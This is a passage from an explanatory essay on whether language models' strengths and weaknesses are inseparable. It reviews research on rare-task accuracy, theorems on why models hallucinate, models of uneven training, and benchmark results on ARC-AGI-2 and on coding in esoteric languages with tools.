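OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, allowed a test of this because it was trained to reason at length before answering. It was probably also trained heavily on next-word prediction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave it some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

With o1, the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks nearly closed. For instance, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy, and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. Earlier models had done far worse on the second-letter task.

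Scores that close to the maximum could hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. The model also decoded the common cipher better than the rare one when the hidden message was an unlikely sentence. Even on the acronyms, it used far more tokens for the rare version.

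The probability of the answer still had a large effect on o1's accuracy, which ranged on the cipher from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Written reasoning may not remove this effect, because a model generates its reasoning in the same way as its answers. The Decoder's *language models use a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning* describes a cipher study that supports this. When GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 wrote out their steps, their accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer, what they had memorised, and the number of steps.

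On these tasks, reasoning training reduced the weakness while making the model better overall, which is the opposite of what inseparability predicts. But some of the weakness remained, so a defender of inseparability could say that the part that training removed never came from the mechanism.

Later studies of related questions give mixed results. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models still prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one when the words in both are rare. When a visible ending marked the difference, as in "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", the preference stayed stable or sometimes grew stronger. Sensitivity to rare words therefore depends on the type of grammar. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that models did worse than simple baseline programs on newly invented language tasks. It mentions next-word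 prediction and the novelty of the tasks as possible explanations.

A new task is also a rare one, so the two explanations often predict the same thing. Their predictions differ when the task stays the same. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% to 13% on a single familiar cipher, so the novelty of the task can't explain the drop.

### Generalising beyond the data

One view is that a language model's correct answers to new questions and its *hallucinations*, or fluent falsehoods, come from the same process. A model would be of little use if it could only repeat its training data, so it has to go beyond the data to answer new questions, and sometimes the answer it produces is false.

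Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In the first, the model contradicts something in its training data. Developers can correct these errors because the data are finite. In the second, the model generalises wrongly to a case outside the data. Xu argues that errors of the second kind are inevitable in an *open world*, where the tasks aren't fixed in advance and the future may not resemble the past.

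The argument relies on David Hume's problem of induction and on the no-free-lunch theorems, and Xu acknowledges that, like them, it applies equally to people. It therefore shows that every learner will make some mistakes, but not how many, or whether machines will make more than people do. Suzuki and colleagues proved that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small with enough good data and suitable algorithms. Xu accepts this for cases where the test questions resemble the training data, but denies that an open world guarantees such a resemblance.

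#### A lower bound on false statements

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala give a more exact argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). They consider *arbitrary* facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. They also assume the model is *calibrated*, which roughly means the probabilities it gives to different kinds of statement match how often those kinds occur.

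Suppose the training data consist of 1,000 reports that each state one such fact, and 200 of them state a fact found in no other report. A standard statistical estimate, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is that about 200/1,000 = 20% of future reports will state a fact that isn't in the data. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to statements that aren't in the data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the much more numerous false ones. If there are 99 plausible falsehoods for every unseen truth, about 19.8% of the statements it generates will be false.

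In general, the theorem says that

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections.

A language model can't both match the statistics of text and avoid falsehoods about arbitrary facts. This result is the closest the literature comes to a proof that the strengths and weaknesses of language models are inseparable. It doesn't cover facts that follow a rule, such as the answers to sums, or facts that appear many times in the training data.

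The theorem also concerns a narrow strength. A user who asks for someone's birthday wants the right date or an admission that the model doesn't know it, not dates generated in realistic proportions. Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues make this point in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A program that answers questions from a fixed table and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. Further training can also move a model away from the calibrated predictor that the theorem describes.

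#### Breadth against validity

Another group of theorems concerns whether a system can produce everything valid and nothing invalid. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan set up the problem in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). A *language* here is any set of valid strings. The generator has a list of possible languages and receives more and more examples from one of them, without being told which. It must produce new strings from that language.

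Suppose one possible language is the set of all integers, and each of the others contains every integer from some negative number upwards. A cautious generator can always produce a number larger than any it has seen. Its output will be correct whichever language is the true one, but it leaves out most of what it could have produced.

To cover the whole language, the generator has to determine how far down the numbers go. If the lowest example so far is −7, the language might end there or continue. A generator that tries −8 might produce an invalid number, and one that doesn't might miss valid ones. No rule for deciding whether to go lower works for every language on the list and every order of examples.

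Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any list of languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some generator can eventually produce only valid strings. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that for many lists, a large class of generators, including next-word predictors, can't achieve both validity and breadth from valid examples alone.

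They also proved that invalid examples remove the conflict. In the number example, the generator could treat the language as having no lowest number until someone labels −8 as invalid. The conflict therefore depends on having only valid examples, and post-training can supply invalid ones when people or programs mark a model's false answers as false. These theorems describe what happens after an unlimited number of examples, so they don't give an error rate for any real model.

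#### The price of saying "I don't know"

A model that is allowed to abstain can avoid many hallucinations, but it loses the guesses that would have been right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with 95% confidence and 40 with 30% confidence, and is right at those rates. If it abstained on the 40, it would avoid about 28 wrong answers and lose about 12 right ones.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | No answer |
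|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Answer only when 95% sure | 57 | 3 | 40 |

Abstaining avoids 28 errors and gives up 12 correct answers. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores 69 and abstaining scores 57. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because this kind of grading rewards guessing.

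They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and the cautious policy wins by 54 to 38.

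Xu objects that nobody wants a machine that answers only what it has memorised. A machine told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2. This is a good objection to a lookup table but not to a confidence threshold, because a model can be very confident about an answer it has worked out.

The number of correct answers a model loses by abstaining also depends on how well it can tell which of its answers are likely to be right. Suppose better training lets it separate the 40 doubtful questions into 10 that it gets right 90% of the time and 30 that it gets right 10% of the time. If it answers only the 10, it gets 66 right and 4 wrong in total, recovering 9 of the 12 lost answers with one more error. For fixed knowledge and judgement, fewer errors mean fewer correct answers, but with better judgement the model loses fewer correct answers for each error it avoids.

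Xu similarly objects to using a second model to check the first one's answers, since the checker also has to generalise and will sometimes be wrong. This shows that a checker can't be perfect, but it may still catch most errors, especially where checking is easier than answering. For example, a program can test whether a route visits every city on a list much more easily than it can find a short route.

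### Uneven training

A third possibility is that models are weak wherever they had little training. This fits what Epoch AI calls the contingent explanation of general capability, in which each ability has to be developed separately. Three papers from 2026 try to turn the idea into a theory of jaggedness, using an economic model, an analysis of optimisation and a small experiment.

#### Gaps between known points

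In Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, tasks are points on a line, and the model knows the right answer at some points scattered randomly along it. Between two known points it has to interpolate. The right answer changes along the line as a random walk, so the model's expected squared error at a task *x* between known points *a* and *b* is

(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*).

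The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In the middle of a gap of length 2 it is 0.5, and in the middle of a gap of length 8 it is 2.

Gans uses the model to explain why people encounter more failures than an average score suggests. If a bridge has one span of 2 metres and another of 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long span, so the average span *under the walker* is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In the same way, a random task is more likely to fall in a large gap than in a small one.

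Gans represents a bigger model as having more known points. Doubling the points halves the spans, to 1 and 4 metres. Every part of the bridge is safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer span, so the relative unevenness is the same.

Unevenness relative to a model's own average matters less if the standard is fixed, as human performance roughly is, because the model can stay just as uneven while falling below that standard on fewer and fewer tasks. In Gans's model, the share of tasks that lie in a gap longer than *g* is (1 + λ*g*)e^(−λ*g*), where λ is the density of known points. As λ rises from 1 to 2 to 4, the share in gaps longer than 2 falls from 41% to 9% to 0.3%.

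The model also doesn't support inseparability, because adding a known point inside a gap reduces the error there without increasing it elsewhere. Gans's paper is purely theoretical, and it assumes a single dimension of tasks and randomly placed knowledge to keep the mathematics manageable. It shows that jaggedness could arise without trade-offs but leaves open whether real jaggedness does.

#### A budget of training updates

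Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, reintroduce trade-offs between abilities. They measure how much each training step affects each ability, as a share of the step's total effect on all abilities, and call this share *optimisation energy*. An ability that does little to reduce the training loss gets a small share and so develops slowly.

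They prove that if training has a fixed budget and one ability gets a larger share, the guaranteed minimum gain for the others falls on average, unless the abilities help one another. Much of this follows from the definition, because the shares always add up to one, whether or not the abilities compete. Suppose one training step improves both coding and mathematics by 10 points, and another improves coding by 10 points and leaves mathematics unchanged. Coding gains the same amount in both steps, but its share is half in the first and the whole in the second.

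Shu and Wei allow for this with a *coupling* term, which is positive when training one ability helps another and negative when it interferes. The theorem doesn't establish which abilities help each other and which interfere, which is the important question. They also assume that no ability under study gets worse during training, so their jaggedness consists of uneven gains, not losses.

Their paper is mainly theoretical, but it makes predictions that developers could test. A model whose early training concentrates on few abilities should become more uneven later. A bigger model with the same narrow objective should stay uneven. Adding an objective for a neglected ability, such as long-term planning, should restore it, which would mean the weakness is removable. Forcing training to spread its effects evenly should also reduce the unevenness, but it should lower performance somewhat.

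#### An experiment with two layers

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks on a game in which the right prediction is always known. Each round shows the network a board with numbers in five slots. A hidden switch turns on if the total in slot 1 is high, turns off if it is low, and otherwise stays as it was. The network has to predict what kind of board comes next, and the probabilities depend on the switch. It therefore needs to add up the numbers in slot 1 and remember whether the switch is on, but it can ignore the other slots.

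The networks' average error was very small, but on some specially constructed sequences their probabilities were as far off as if they had the switch completely wrong. In a separate check of every possible board, three networks misread 473 boards between them. Of these, 433 had a slot-1 total close to one of the cutoffs between low, middle and high.

To see what the networks had learned, Tsiokos trained a simple classifier to read each slot's total from a network's internal values. It recovered the slot-1 total on 97–98% of boards. For the slots that the prediction didn't need, it recovered the total on only 5–10% of boards, down from 24–37% before training. In a different game where all five totals mattered, all five became readable. Training seems to have developed only what the objective required, as the theory of uneven training predicts.

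Several changes reduced the misreadings. Some networks had also learned to output the totals, but their predictions didn't use that output. Connecting that output to the predictions cut the number of misread boards in three networks from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39, and lowered the average error. The change passes the separability test because it reduced the weakness and improved the strength together.

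The form of the information also mattered. When Tsiokos gave the networks the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, they misread 0, 0 and 2 boards, compared with 317, 121 and 10 when the same totals were given as ordinary numbers.

No single mechanism explains these failures. In some cases the network had the information but didn't use it, and in others the information was in a form that was hard to use. Some failures remain unexplained, since even networks with exact totals sometimes failed on particular sequences. Further training could also undo what a network had learned. Networks that had computed the totals correctly on all 128 test boards got only 13, 2 and 11 right, respectively, after one update aimed only at the prediction. Continuing to train on the totals as well largely prevented this.

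The networks had about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos trained only three for each condition. He says the result has yet to be tested in larger systems. He also developed the general theory that motivated the experiment, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Weaknesses that disappeared

Results from real models can be used for a rougher version of the separability test. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0%, according to OpenAI's own table of September 2026.

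As models improved at these puzzles, their scores in language, mathematics and programming also rose. One might have concluded from the first score that models trained on text are bad at such puzzles by nature, but then they should have stayed bad at them or become worse in the other fields as they improved at the puzzles. The table appeared after Epoch AI had fitted its extended index, in which the best models still trailed experts on abstract puzzles.

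The two scores don't show what removed the weakness. The models differ in their training, and may also differ in how long they reasoned and what software they could use. Developers can also train a model on similar puzzles, and a high score would then show skill at this type of puzzle but not necessarily at every unfamiliar problem. Neither possibility does much to support the claim that the strengths and weaknesses are inseparable, because a weakness that training can remove wasn't necessary.

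Programming in rare languages gives clearer evidence, because researchers tested the same model with and without tools. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of five *esoteric* languages, which people invented as curiosities. One of the five, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, lists about 340 times as many projects under Python as under Brainfuck.

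The low scores are due partly to scarce training data and partly to the languages themselves, which are difficult by design and would trouble human programmers too. But the models did far better in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), where they could edit files, run programs and correct their mistakes. The table combines results from the two studies for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

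| Conditions | Brainfuck problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, with the language's documentation | 2 of 80 |
| Up to five attempts, with error messages | 5 of 80 |
| Full workspace, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 of 80 |
| Full workspace, free to write programs that produce Brainfuck | 79 of 80 |

In the last row, the model usually wrote a Python program that output the Brainfuck program, though nobody had told it to. Python let it name memory cells and reuse working pieces, so it no longer had to keep track of everything in raw symbols. The studies used different procedures, so the change from the second row to the third has several causes, but the last two rows differ only in whether the model could use a program to generate its code.

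The model wasn't retrained between these rows, so tools and working conditions removed the weakness. The model's strength in a common language made up for its weakness in a rare one, even if both had the same cause.

Tools alone weren't enough, however. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved 4 of the 80 Brainfuck problems in the same workspace. Sharma and colleagues then gave the weaker models either written advice based on the strong models' approach or a library of helper code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 12 problems with the advice and rose to 64 with the library, while Haiku reached only 7 with the library. A model needs some skill from training before a tool can make up for what it lacks.

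### Weaknesses that persist

Long mechanical tasks may be one lasting weakness of language models. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models on tasks with exactly one right answer, such as adding numbers or replacing letters. The models usually got the whole answer right when it was short, but their accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain length.

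Rare errors add up over many steps, as they did when a team of specialists worked through ten-step jobs. A model that gets 99.9% of independent steps right completes 90% of 100-step answers without an error, but only 37% of 1,000-step answers. A model that chooses each word from a probability distribution may never reach 100% accuracy per step. But better training can make errors rarer, and an ordinary computer program can add numbers or replace letters without making any.

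McCoy and colleagues noticed the same thing in their own tasks, where GPT-4 did much better when it could run code, though they tried this only informally. They see this as support for their view, since a word predictor should do badly at ciphers and a program should do well. The result does support next-word prediction as a common predictor of the model's errors. It is also evidence that the strengths can be separated from the weaknesses in the combined system, which keeps the model's command of language and gains the program's accuracy.

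False statements about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, are harder to remove. Kalai and Vempala's argument applies to any calibrated predictor, however large, as long as many facts appear only once in its data. A model can't work out a birthday by reasoning if its data don't contain the date. It has to look the date up, if someone has recorded it, or say that it doesn't know, and so do people.

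A weakness can be permanent without putting a model below human level. Human readers also find likely sentences easier to process than unlikely ones, and people are often better at tasks they have practised than at similar new ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect these effects are weaker in people, who can apply an explicit method to any cipher. But they didn't test people under the same conditions, so there is no human score to compare with o1's 47% on the least likely sentences.
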